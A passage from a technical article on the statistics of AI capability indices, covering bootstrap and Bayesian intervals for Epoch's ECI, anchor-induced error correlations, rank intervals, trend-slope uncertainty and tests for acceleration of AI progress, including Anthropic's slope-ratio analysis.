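|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.55 ± 0.20 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.55 ± 0.11 |
| 27 | 2.45 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |

Ho and colleagues write only that they dropped "some fraction" of the benchmarks. The range shows that the trend slope does not depend on a few benchmarks, but it cannot serve as an interval unless the fraction is known. Even if it were known, each end of a 95% range from 100 refits would have a random error of about 0.014.

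The range across benchmark subsets looks almost the same as the reported interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for the trend line, but it reflects the choice of benchmarks, while the trend line's interval reflects how models scatter around the line. If the subsets left out half the benchmarks and the two errors are independent, an interval covering both would be 0.55 ± 0.15.

Ho and colleagues also used random splits of the benchmarks to test whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks on which they report scores. Among benchmarks created since 2024, models averaged 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the reported benchmarks than on the others. They then divided the benchmarks at random into two equal sets, 100 times for each choice of anchor, and compared this difference with the differences between the random sets. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. So scales fitted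 to different random sets of about ten benchmarks can easily disagree by 3 ECI points on the average position of models.

### Epoch's intervals before the Bayesian model

Epoch used three methods in about a year. The error bars in the Rosetta Stone paper were based on a 5% rise in the loss. For an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI refit the trend in "500 ECI bootstrap samples" to get an interval for its slope. Epoch later changed to the Bayesian model. The report on it, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, is dated 4 November 2026 on Barry's staff page, *Epoch AI's Alexander Barry*. The summary there describes the new uncertainty estimates as "better-justified".

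The 90% intervals for positions in the September data are therefore almost certainly bootstrap intervals. This includes the interval for o1-mini in the previous section, so its 90% refers to repeated draws of the data and is only approximately the probability that the interval contains the true position.

Epoch AI does not say what it resampled, but its intervals suggest that it probably drew single scores or whole benchmarks, possibly together with models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is at 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released five days later, is at 145.0, with an interval from 142.5 to 146.8. The first interval is four times as wide as the second, and distance from the anchors cannot explain this because the two models are about equally far from them. Resampling only models would have kept all of Qwen3-Max's own scores, so it could hardly have moved the estimate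 by the 14 points that separate it from the top of its interval. Resampling questions would also be unlikely to move it so far in one direction. The interval looks much more like the one in the four-score example above, where some replicates left out the scores that kept the model's estimate low.

Other models have intervals that extend much further below the estimate than above it. The December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash has an estimate of 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. The February 2025 version has a similar estimate, 135.8, but its interval, from 132.7 to 137.6, is less than half as wide.

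An interval's upper end is also unstable in cases like Qwen3-Max's. If 4% of all possible replicates put a model near 158 and the rest put it below 147, the 95th percentile is below 147, but if 6% put it near 158, the 95th percentile is near 158 too. With 500 replicates, the observed share varies by about one percentage point from run to run, so repeating the bootstrap with another random seed could move the upper end by more than ten points.

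An anchor's errors spread to other models, as the intervals near it show. For all twelve of the other models within two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interval extends much further down (4.3 to 6.3 points) than up (1.2 to 2.3 points). This pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came out unusually high in some replicates, and returning it to 130 moved all its neighbours down.

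### Bootstraps for time horizons and pairwise votes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) calculate intervals for this horizon with a three-level bootstrap. They draw families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, and then runs within each task. If a model is good at one task in a family, it is probably good at the others, so drawing tasks individually would make the intervals too narrow.

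METR can do this because it has results for individual tasks (Krsteski and colleagues count 170). It measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, so a model's horizon depends only on its own results and those human times. Replicates therefore can't lose an anchor model or the link between two models. But the interval leaves out any error in the human times unless the analyst resamples those too.

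LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of users, who see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The chance that model i beats model j follows the same logistic curve as the ECI, with model j's position in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Early versions of the leaderboard drew votes with replacement and refitted all ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) compares this method with the sandwich estimator, which combines the curvature of the likelihood with the observed scatter in the votes. The estimator requires only one fit and allows for some errors in the assumed curve.

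With thousands of votes per model, either method gives narrow intervals. If a model has 10,000 votes against an equally strong opponent with a known rating, its rating has a standard error of about 3.5 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This calculation treats votes as independent, but one user may cast many of them, with the same tastes and similar prompts. Resampling whole users would allow for that, as METR does for tasks by resampling whole families.

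## Intervals for gaps, ranks and anchored scores

Epoch AI rescales every refit or posterior draw of the ECI so that its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. This moves the errors in the anchors' raw positions into every other model's interval.

### How the anchors' errors spread

Let u = (ECI − 130)/20, so that u is 0 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 at GPT-5 and 1.6 for a model at 162. Suppose a fit misses the raw positions of a model, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of GPT-5 by e_m, e_S and e_G, all in ECI points. If the errors are small, the model's published position is off by

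e_m − (1 − u)e_S − u·e_G

For a model at 162, this is e_m + 0.6e_S − 1.6e_G. If the estimate for GPT-5 is one point too low and the other two are correct, the two anchors are 19 points apart instead of 20. Rescaling multiplies all distances by 20/19, which moves the model from 162 to 163.7, close to the formula's 1.6-point increase.

If the three errors are independent and have the same standard error s, the published position has a standard error of

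s√(1 + (1 − u)² + u²)

This is smallest at 140, halfway between the anchors, where it is about 1.2s. It rises to 1.4s at 150 and 2.0s at 162, and would reach 3.1s for a model at 180, even if that model's own scores were just as informative.

The table applies this to six models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The models' published 90% intervals come from bootstrap refits. The last column divides the width of each interval by the formula's factor to show how wide the interval would be without the anchors' contribution.

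| Model | Position | Width of 90% interval | Factor from anchors | Width ÷ factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Claude Fable 5's interval is over a third wider than Claude Opus 4.5's, but its distance from the anchors can account for the whole difference. Distance also partly explains why LLaMA-7B's interval is wide. After dividing out the effect of distance, LLaMA-7B's and GPT-4o's intervals are still wider than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own error is probably larger than GPT-5's, and it has a weight of 1 at a score of 130 and 2.7 at a score of 96.

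### When the errors are correlated

An error that shifts or stretches the whole raw scale cancels, because it moves the anchors along with everything else. More generally, if every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, all the standard errors above are multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

In practice, errors are more strongly correlated for some pairs of models than for others. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, and the two probably share many benchmarks and much of their test setup. If GPT-5's score on a benchmark is unusually high for a reason that also applies to GPT-5.1, the error cancels when we measure one model relative to the other. A correlation of about 0.75 between their errors would be enough to explain why GPT-5.1's interval is half as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's.

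Errors that the newest models share with each other but not with the anchors do not cancel in anchored scores. Suppose GPT-5 is an anchor and scores close to zero on a very hard benchmark. If that benchmark turns out to be harder than the fit estimated, all the models that do well on it move up relative to GPT-5. The error affects all their anchored scores but barely changes the gaps between them.

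### Other anchors, other intervals

Interval widths depend on the anchors, so widths from two scales are comparable only if their anchors match. The one-axis scale in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has nearly the same anchors as the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But it uses GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, whereas Epoch takes the model's best score across settings, so the 20 points between its anchors probably cover a slightly smaller capability difference. The paper also plots 80% intervals, and a 90% interval for the same estimate would be 28% wider.

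An index could instead set its zero at the average of all its models' positions and its unit by their spread. With a couple of hundred models, the errors in the average and spread would mostly cancel out, and every model would have an interval, with a standard error close to s anywhere on the scale. But each new release would shift the average and therefore every model's score. Anchoring the scale to two fixed models is easier to explain and gives more stable scores.

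### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a gap

If two models have independent errors and equally wide 90% intervals, the intervals stop overlapping when the models are 3.29 standard errors apart (1.645 for each). The gap between the models has a standard error only √2 times that of a single position, so its 90% interval excludes zero once they are more than 2.33 standard errors apart. So the two models' intervals can overlap by up to 29% of their length while the data still support a difference.

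Shared errors make the overlap even less informative. If the correlation between the two positions is 0.75, the gap's interval can exclude zero while the models' intervals overlap across 65% of their length.

Anchoring alone produces a correlation of about that size. For two models g points apart, the error in the gap is

e_A − e_B − (g/20)(e_G − e_S)

When g is 1 point, the anchors' errors have a weight of only 0.05. If the raw errors are independent, two models near 162 would each have a standard error of 2.0s, but the gap between them would have a standard error of only 1.4s. Combining the two published intervals as if they were independent would give 2.8s, twice the correct value.

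Non-overlapping intervals are easier to interpret. If model A's interval lies entirely above model B's, at most 5% of draws put A below its interval and at most 5% put B above its own. So B can be ahead in at most 10% of draws, whatever the correlation between the two models' scores.

Models with largely overlapping intervals sometimes switch order. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's earlier data, but GPT-5.2 is ahead by 0.3 points in the September 2026 data.

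### Computing the gap within each draw

To get an interval for a gap, the analyst subtracts one model's position from the other's within each posterior draw or bootstrap replicate and takes percentiles of the differences. These ten invented draws for three imaginary models vary about as much as the leading models' real positions do.

| Draw | Model A | Model B | Model C | A − B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
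| 1 | 162.8 | 161.2 | 160.6 | 1.6 | A |
| 2 | 159.9 | 159.7 | 160.2 | 0.2 | C |
| 3 | 163.6 | 163.9 | 162.6 | −0.3 | B |
| 4 | 162.6 | 159.9 | 160.6 | 2.7 | A |
| 5 | 165.2 | 163.3 | 164.3 | 1.9 | A |
| 6 | 160.0 | 158.3 | 158.8 | 1.7 | A |
| 7 | 162.9 | 162.8 | 162.0 | 0.1 | A |
| 8 | 161.3 | 161.8 | 160.4 | −0.5 | B |
| 9 | 164.3 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 1.8 | A |
| 10 | 161.4 | 160.6 | 158.8 | 0.8 | A |

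A ranges from 159.9 to 165.2 and B from 158.3 to 163.9, so their ranges mostly overlap. Their positions each have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the positions were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but it is 1.1 because A and B tend to be high in the same draws. The average gap is 1.0 points, and A is ahead in eight draws out of ten.

Comparing values from different draws would be a mistake, because the scale can shift between draws. B's 163.3 in draw 5 is well above A's 160.0 in draw 6, but the whole top of the scale is high in draw 5, where A is at 165.2. A real analysis needs hundreds or thousands of draws, since with ten, the 80% of draws in which A leads could easily have been 60% or 100%. With posterior draws, this share is the probability that A is more capable, and with bootstrap replicates it approximates that probability.

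Subtracting within draws also gives an anchor model an interval when it is compared with another model. Readers can work out this interval without the draws, because the anchor has the same value in all of them. GPT-5.1's interval runs from 148.55 to 150.84, so its gap to GPT-5, an anchor, runs from −1.5 to 0.8. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4.3 points above the June version, which is also an anchor, with an interval from −0.2 to 8.7.

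### The chance of being first

In the invented draws, A comes first in seven out of ten, B in two and C in one. A's chance of being first (70%) is lower than its chance of beating B (80%) or C (90%), because to be first it must beat both in the same draw. Adding more models with similar scores would lower A's chance of being first further, even if A were still more likely than not to beat each one.

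Ranks do not depend on the anchors, because rescaling a draw keeps the models in the same order as long as GPT-5 comes out above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that draw. A different pair of anchors would therefore change the interval for every model's position but not any model's probability of ranking first.

### Intervals for ranks

Taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of a model's rank across draws works when the models are far enough apart, but fails when many are nearly equal. If 20 models have practically the same true position and independent errors, their estimates will differ by chance, and resampling adds new noise around those estimates. Typically only about six of the 20 will come first in at least 5% of replicates. The truly best model is about as likely as any other to be among those six, so its nominal 90% interval includes first place only about 30% of the time. Posterior draws with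 flat priors on positions, like Epoch's, have the same problem.

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a method that avoids this by working from gaps. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the method and an R package that implements it, with an example that ranks countries by their pupils' results in the PISA tests. Applied to one AI model, it has four steps:

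1. Calculate the model's gap to every other model, and the standard error of each gap. The squared standard error is the sum of the two positions' variances minus twice their covariance.
2. Simulate many sets of errors with the estimated variances and covariances. In each set, divide the error in every gap by that gap's standard error and record the largest result, ignoring signs. For a 90% interval, the critical value is the 90th percentile of these maxima.
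3. Count the models that are ahead by more than the critical value times the gap's standard error, and those that are behind by more than that.
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead. The worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind.

Taking the largest error in step 2 accounts for the higher chance that at least one interval is wrong when there are several gaps. A 90% interval for one gap uses a critical value of 1.645 standard errors. For three gaps to equally well measured rivals, the critical value is about 2.06, and it grows with the number of rivals. A stepwise version first rules out the models that are clearly different, then calculates a smaller critical value for the rest.

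The resulting interval covers one model's rank. To cover all models' ranks at once, Chetverikov and colleagues take the maximum over every pair of models, which gives a larger critical value and wider intervals. A third option is to list all models that might belong in the top five, or in a top group of any other size. A top-five list has at least five names and usually more.

The csranks package suits linked scales because it accepts correlated estimates. An older package, ICRanks, assumes the estimates are independent and normally distributed, so it would treat the error shared by all the newest models as separate errors. Csranks still requires estimates to be roughly normal in large samples, which is doubtful for a model with an interval as lopsided as Qwen3-Max's. The analyst should also use raw positions instead of anchored ones, because on the anchored scale the gap between Claude 3.5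 Sonnet and GPT-5 has a standard error of zero, and step 2 would divide by it.

### The four leaders of September 2026

Four models stand close together at the top of Epoch AI's September table:

| Model | Position | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 158.91–164.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | 158.72–164.44 |

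This table alone supports some conclusions. Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 points above GPT-5, with an interval from 9.3 to 15.8. The interval for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, ends at 158.62. The four leaders' intervals lie entirely above it, so each leader is ahead of Luna in at least 90% of refits. Claude Fable 5's interval overlaps those of ten models, including the other three leaders. This suggests a rank between first and eleventh, but that range is not a 90% interval, because each comparison with a model outside the range has its own chance of error.

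The order of the four models depends on the correlations between their errors, which the table does not give. The next calculation assumes normal errors, a standard error of 1.8 points for each model (roughly what the interval widths imply) and the same correlation for every pair. The last four columns give each model's chance of being the best.

| Correlation | Fable 5 minus Sol (90% interval) | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Opus 5 | Sol |
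|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.8 to 5.6 | 41% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.75 | −0.7 to 3.5 | 58% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 2.7 | 74% | 14% | 10% | 2% |

All three rows are compatible with the published intervals. The first row is the least plausible, since the anchors' errors alone should produce a strong correlation at positions this far above GPT-5. The table is even compatible with Claude Fable 5 leading in almost every refit, because its position and both ends of its interval are higher than those of the other three.

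With a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol just excludes zero. But anyone who picks the first and last of four models after seeing the results has to allow for every comparison they could have made. The gap is 1.8 times its standard error, less than the 2.06 needed to separate two of the four models in a rank interval, so Claude Fable 5 could still rank anywhere from first to fourth.

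Four equally capable models could easily produce such a table. With a correlation of 0.75, the error a model does not share with the others has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The highest and lowest of four equal models would then be 1.9 points apart on average, more than the 1.4 points between the highest and lowest of the four leaders. The highest of four equal models would also be 0.9 points too high on average, because the top place tends to go to a model with an error in its favor.

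A comparison with June is weak evidence that the leaders share much of their error. In June, ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had gained roughly 1.5 points, and the lead was still close to one point.

Later leads are just as hard to judge from the scores alone. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the gap's standard error is 1.3 points, as in the middle row above, a lead of exactly two points would mean a probability of about 94% that GPT-6 Astra is more capable. If it is 2.5 points, as in the first row, the probability is 79%. In November, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra "matches" Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. With a standard error of 1.3 points for the gap, the true capabilities of two models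 with identical scores could still differ by two points in either direction.

Epoch AI could answer these questions without new tests by counting how often each model scores above each of the others in the refits used to compute the September intervals. For every pair, this would give the probability that one model is ahead of the other.

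## Intervals for trend slopes and claims of acceleration

Analysts usually measure the speed of progress by estimating every model's position, then fitting a straight line to the frontier models' positions against release date. The slope of that line is the trend. The interval that statistics packages report for the slope is calculated as if the positions were exact and the list of frontier models were known, but both are uncertain on a linked scale.

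### Thirteen records in 21 months

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to its September 2026 data. Among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, 13 set a record on release. The series starts with o1-mini in September 2024, at 136.6, and ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.5.

The quickest estimate uses only these two models, which are 25.8 points and 1.74 years apart, giving a slope of 14.9 points a year. The widths of their 90% intervals imply standard errors of about 1.5 and 2.0 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 points for the gap and 1.4 points a year for the slope.

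A regression through all 13 models gives 14.2 points a year, which Epoch rounds to 14. Its standard error is

SE = s / √Σ(t_m − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, t_m is a model's release date in years and t̄ is the average date. Here s is 1.16 points and the square root is 1.84 years, so the standard error is 0.63 and the 90% interval runs from 13.1 to 15.3.

The value of s is surprisingly low. Excluding GPT-5, which is an anchor, the models' standard errors average 1.4 points. Independent errors of that size would typically scatter the models around the line by more than 1.16 points, even if true progress followed the line exactly. The models probably share much of their error, for example because they were tested on the same benchmarks. An error that raises the estimates for all the newest models together tilts the line but leaves the models close to it,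 so the regression cannot detect the error.

Errors in the anchors work the same way. If the fit puts the two anchors one point too close together, the slope rises by about 0.7 points a year, and the line fits as well as before.

Epoch's own interval for the slope includes such errors, because it runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes in 500 bootstrap refits. We can use the 90% band that Epoch draws for the next frontier model to estimate how much these slopes vary. The band widens from 6.1 points in mid-2025 to 10.1 points at the start of 2027. In Epoch's formula, the scatter around each refit's line is the same at all dates, so the band can widen only because the refits have different slopes. A standard deviation of about 1.6 points a year in the slopes would explain the widening.

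| Method | Slope (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First and last model, independent errors | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| Regression, scatter around the line only | 14.2 | 0.63 |
| Regression, independent position errors only | 14.2 | 0.84 |
| Regression in each of Epoch's refits | 14.2 | about 1.6 |

The ordinary regression interval is therefore less than half as wide as it should be. The difference between the last two rows is further evidence of shared errors.

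### Why frontier models tend to score too high

A model joins the series only if its estimated position is higher than all earlier ones. This favours models whose scores happened to come out too high. The next table shows the effect for a new model and a single record-holder whose estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point.

| True lead of the new model | Chance that it sets a record | Average overestimate if it does |
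|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 24% | 0.92 points |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 points |
| 1 point | 76% | 0.29 points |
| 2 points | 92% | 0.11 points |
| 3 points | 98% | 0.03 points |

The effect is largest when progress is slow. Suppose developers release ten equally capable models one after another. On average, 2.9 of them will set a record (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10), and the last record will be 1.54 standard errors above their shared expected score. A line through the records would always rise, even though nothing had improved, because each record is higher than the one before.

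An overestimate biases the slope only if it changes over time, for instance because more developers compete at the top; a constant one would just raise the whole line. The highest score among two equally capable models is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, and among five it is too high by 1.16. If the standard error, excluding error the models share, is 0.9 points, going from two equal models to five over the 1.74 years of Epoch's series would add about 0.3 points a year to the slope.

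The bias is probably small for Epoch's reasoning models, because their records are 2.2 points apart on average and luck matters little when gaps are that large. A few gaps are much smaller, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.

### Picking the records again in every draw

To account for uncertainty about which models set records, the analyst repeats the whole second step in every posterior draw or bootstrap replicate. Each time, the analyst orders the models by release date, keeps those that beat all earlier ones, and fits a line through them. The resulting slopes give the interval. Epoch probably does this, because its formula gives each refit its own degrees of freedom, which would be unnecessary if every refit used the same 13 models.

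Epoch's series of non-reasoning models shows how much the choice can matter. It has ten records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and a slope of 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 is at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The table gives the results with GPT-4 at each end of its interval and all other models unchanged.

| GPT-4's position | Slope with the same ten models | Slope with records picked again |
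|---|---|---|
| 120.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 (12 models) |
| 126.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 (10 models) |
| 130.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 (6 models) |

If GPT-4 were at 130.1, it would be ahead of the next four models in the series, so none of them would have set a record. A fixed list would still include them and give a slope of 4.7 instead of 3.2.

Picking the model with the highest estimate again in each replicate does not remove the bias towards models whose estimates are high by chance, and can make that bias worse. With ten equally capable models, the highest estimate is 1.54 standard errors too high on average. A replicate adds new noise of about the same size to each estimate, so its highest estimate is 2.18 standard errors too high on average. An analyst can subtract the increase of 0.64 standard errors from the original highest estimate, but this corrects less than half of its bias.

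Choosing the models without looking at their scores is safer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits its trends to four versions of the data, one of which contains all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lucky score cannot get a model into that version, but the trend line no longer describes the frontier exactly, and someone has to decide which releases count as main ones. Another version fills in a value for every day between records, so that a period with many releases does not get extra weight. Epoch's broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

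### Plausible values

Education surveys have long faced the same two-step problem. In PISA, each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the survey cannot measure any one pupil precisely. PISA therefore publishes several plausible values for each pupil, drawn from the posterior distribution of the pupil's ability, rather than a single score. Researchers run their regression once with each set of values and combine the results using Rubin's rules.

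These rules add the variance within draws to the variance between them, but Epoch's percentiles for the trend slope include only the variance between refits. They show how the slope would change if the same models had different estimated positions, but not how it would change if developers had released somewhat better or worse models on those dates. Adding the variance within refits raises the standard error from 1.6 to √(0.63² + 1.6²) = 1.7 points a year, which gives a 90% interval of about 11.4 to 17.0. (This counts some error twice, since the scatter around the line already includes errors in the positions.) The omission matters more for the non-reasoning models, whose regression has a standard error of 1.2.

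If the prior pulls positions towards a common average, the method also requires the draws to take account of every variable in the later regression. Otherwise the prior raises the oldest models' positions and lowers the newest ones', which makes the slope too shallow. PISA therefore uses pupils' background data when it draws the values. Epoch's newer Bayesian fit avoids this bias by using flat priors on positions, although its draws will scatter around the trend line more than the true positions do.

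### Fitting capability and time together

The analyst can also put the trend into the statistical model itself:

C_m = a + b·t_m + u_m

Here b is the trend slope and u_m is model m's departure from the trend, with standard deviation τ. A single fit estimates b along with all positions, difficulties and benchmark slopes, so the posterior for b accounts for their uncertainty.

Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013) built a more flexible version for pupils who take reading tests repeatedly. In their dynamic item response model, a pupil's ability at each test equals their ability at the previous one plus expected growth and a random step. An AI model normally stays the same after release, so a version for AI would have to follow something that changes, such as one developer's successive models.

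A joint fit uses the data efficiently, but it pulls the estimated positions toward the assumed trend. Suppose τ is 1.2 points and a new model's own scores put it 6 points above the trend, with a standard error of 2. The scores get a weight of 1.2²/(1.2² + 2²) = 0.26, so the fit places the model only 1.6 points above the trend. If the jump is real, the fit leaves out most of it until more models also score above the trend. Letting b change over time reduces this problem but gives much wider intervals. The two-step method with repeated draws is easier to defend for testing whether progress has sped up, because it does not assume a steady trend when it estimates the positions.

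### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether their trend, which averaged 0.55 units a year, had changed slope. They fitted two straight lines with one breakpoint and estimated the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. The break came in April 2024 (March in their chart's caption), with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for an acceleration.

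A ratio of slopes does not depend on the anchors. Converting to ECI points multiplies both slopes by about 24, giving 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, and the factor cancels in the ratio. An error in the distance between the ECI's anchors also cancels if the analyst calculates the ratio within each draw. Dividing two published slopes as if their errors were independent would count that error twice. The ratio still depends on the logistic curve, because a different curve could stretch one part of the scale more than another.

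The method often detects acceleration when there is none. Ho and colleagues simulated a decade with 600 models and 30 benchmarks, testing each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also reported acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where there was none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed.

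Such an alarm is weak evidence. If the method catches 95% of real accelerations, an alarm is 2.5 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. Someone who thought an acceleration had a 20% chance would raise that estimate to 38% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a monitoring tool, combined with other evidence.

Searching for the date is one reason for the false alarms. Suppose an analyst tests ten possible dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 40% of the time. The real risk is lower, because neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, but it is still well above 5%. The chosen date can also fall near the end of the series, where the later slope is estimated from very few models. With the same scatter as in Epoch's series, four models spread over half a year would give a slope with a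 standard error of about 3 points a year, five times that of the full series.

An interval is too narrow if it treats the chosen break date as known. The analyst should repeat the search for the date in every draw, then report the spread of both the date and the ratio of the slopes before and after it. It also helps to simulate data without a break and raise the threshold for reporting one until only 5% of the simulations exceed it.

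### What counts as "before"

Published estimates of the older, slower trend differ more than those of the newer one. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the data back to December 2021 and finds gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. It warns that positions from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4 and finds gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

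GPT-4 strongly influences that comparison because nearly a year passed before another model in the series set a record. Without it, the other nine models rise by 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the two slopes falls from 2.2 to 1.3. There is no good reason to drop GPT-4, because the long pause after it was real. But its position is uncertain by several points, and the earlier table shows that the ratio is 1.6 with GPT-4 at one end of its interval and 4.4 at the other.

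Epoch's band for non-reasoning models implies that their slope also has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points a year across refits. If we add the scatter around each line and treat the two slopes as independent, a rough 90% interval for their ratio is 1.3 to 3.8. The data support an acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

Part of the speed-up was a single jump. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about four months of progress at the newer rate. A fit with two lines that must meet at a breakpoint cannot show a jump, so the jump appears as a steeper slope or an earlier break. This may be why the break that Ho and colleagues estimate falls several months before the first reasoning models.

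All these intervals assume straight-line trends. Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight kinds of curve, including a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and an exponential. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. To see which curves were close to the best, it left out one observation at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. Epoch describes this technique as approximate and says it does not provide rigorous confidence intervals.

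On a fourth measure, based on the second version of WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This could mean that progress sped up mainly in areas that developers trained for. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little for a strong test.

### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic uses a ratio of slopes when it decides how dangerous a new model could be. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from AI doing the research, and Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which reports the model's capabilities and risks. The Anthropic ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks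 link the internal scores to the public ones, so its values are not comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic did not search for the best break date. It calculated the ratio for three breakpoints, each at one of the three preceding models, and found values from 1.86 to 4.3. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* transcribes the slopes from the card's chart:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
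|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes agree closely, and nearly all the variation comes from the later ones. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the later slope covers only about two months, from that model to Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's estimated position were 2 points too high, that slope would be about 12 points a year too steep.

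The range from 1.86 to 4.3 shows how much the ratio depends on the breakpoint, but it is not a confidence interval, and the card gives none for the ratio. The card does give error bars for the positions, based on 100 refits that each used a random 80% of the benchmarks. The variance between these refits is only a quarter (0.2/0.8) of what a new set of benchmarks would produce, according to the formula for benchmark subsets in the section on resampling. The bars should therefore be about twice as long. Anthropic already calls Mythos Preview's bars quite large, and explains that few of the benchmarks are hard enough for the model.

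Anthropic checked for false alarms by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, which shows whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public ECI, so the break may depend partly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

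Some of the ratios are above 2 and some are below, so they could not show whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, mainly because it traced the gains to human research through interviews with its staff.

The ratio is still hard to interpret after later releases. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as a sign that progress was not accelerating further. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released between the two, could not lower the ratio because Anthropic's method ignores models that don't advance its frontier.

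A single jump followed by progress at the old speed would also produce a high ratio at first. Suppose the old slope is 15 points a year and a model released half a year after the breakpoint is 6 points above the old line. The slope from the breakpoint to that model is 27 points a year, for a ratio of 1.8. If later models stay 6 points above the old line, the ratio falls to 1.4 one year after the breakpoint and 1.2 after two years. Reporting the jump and the change in slope separately would distinguish the two cases, but estimating both requires several models after the breakpoint.

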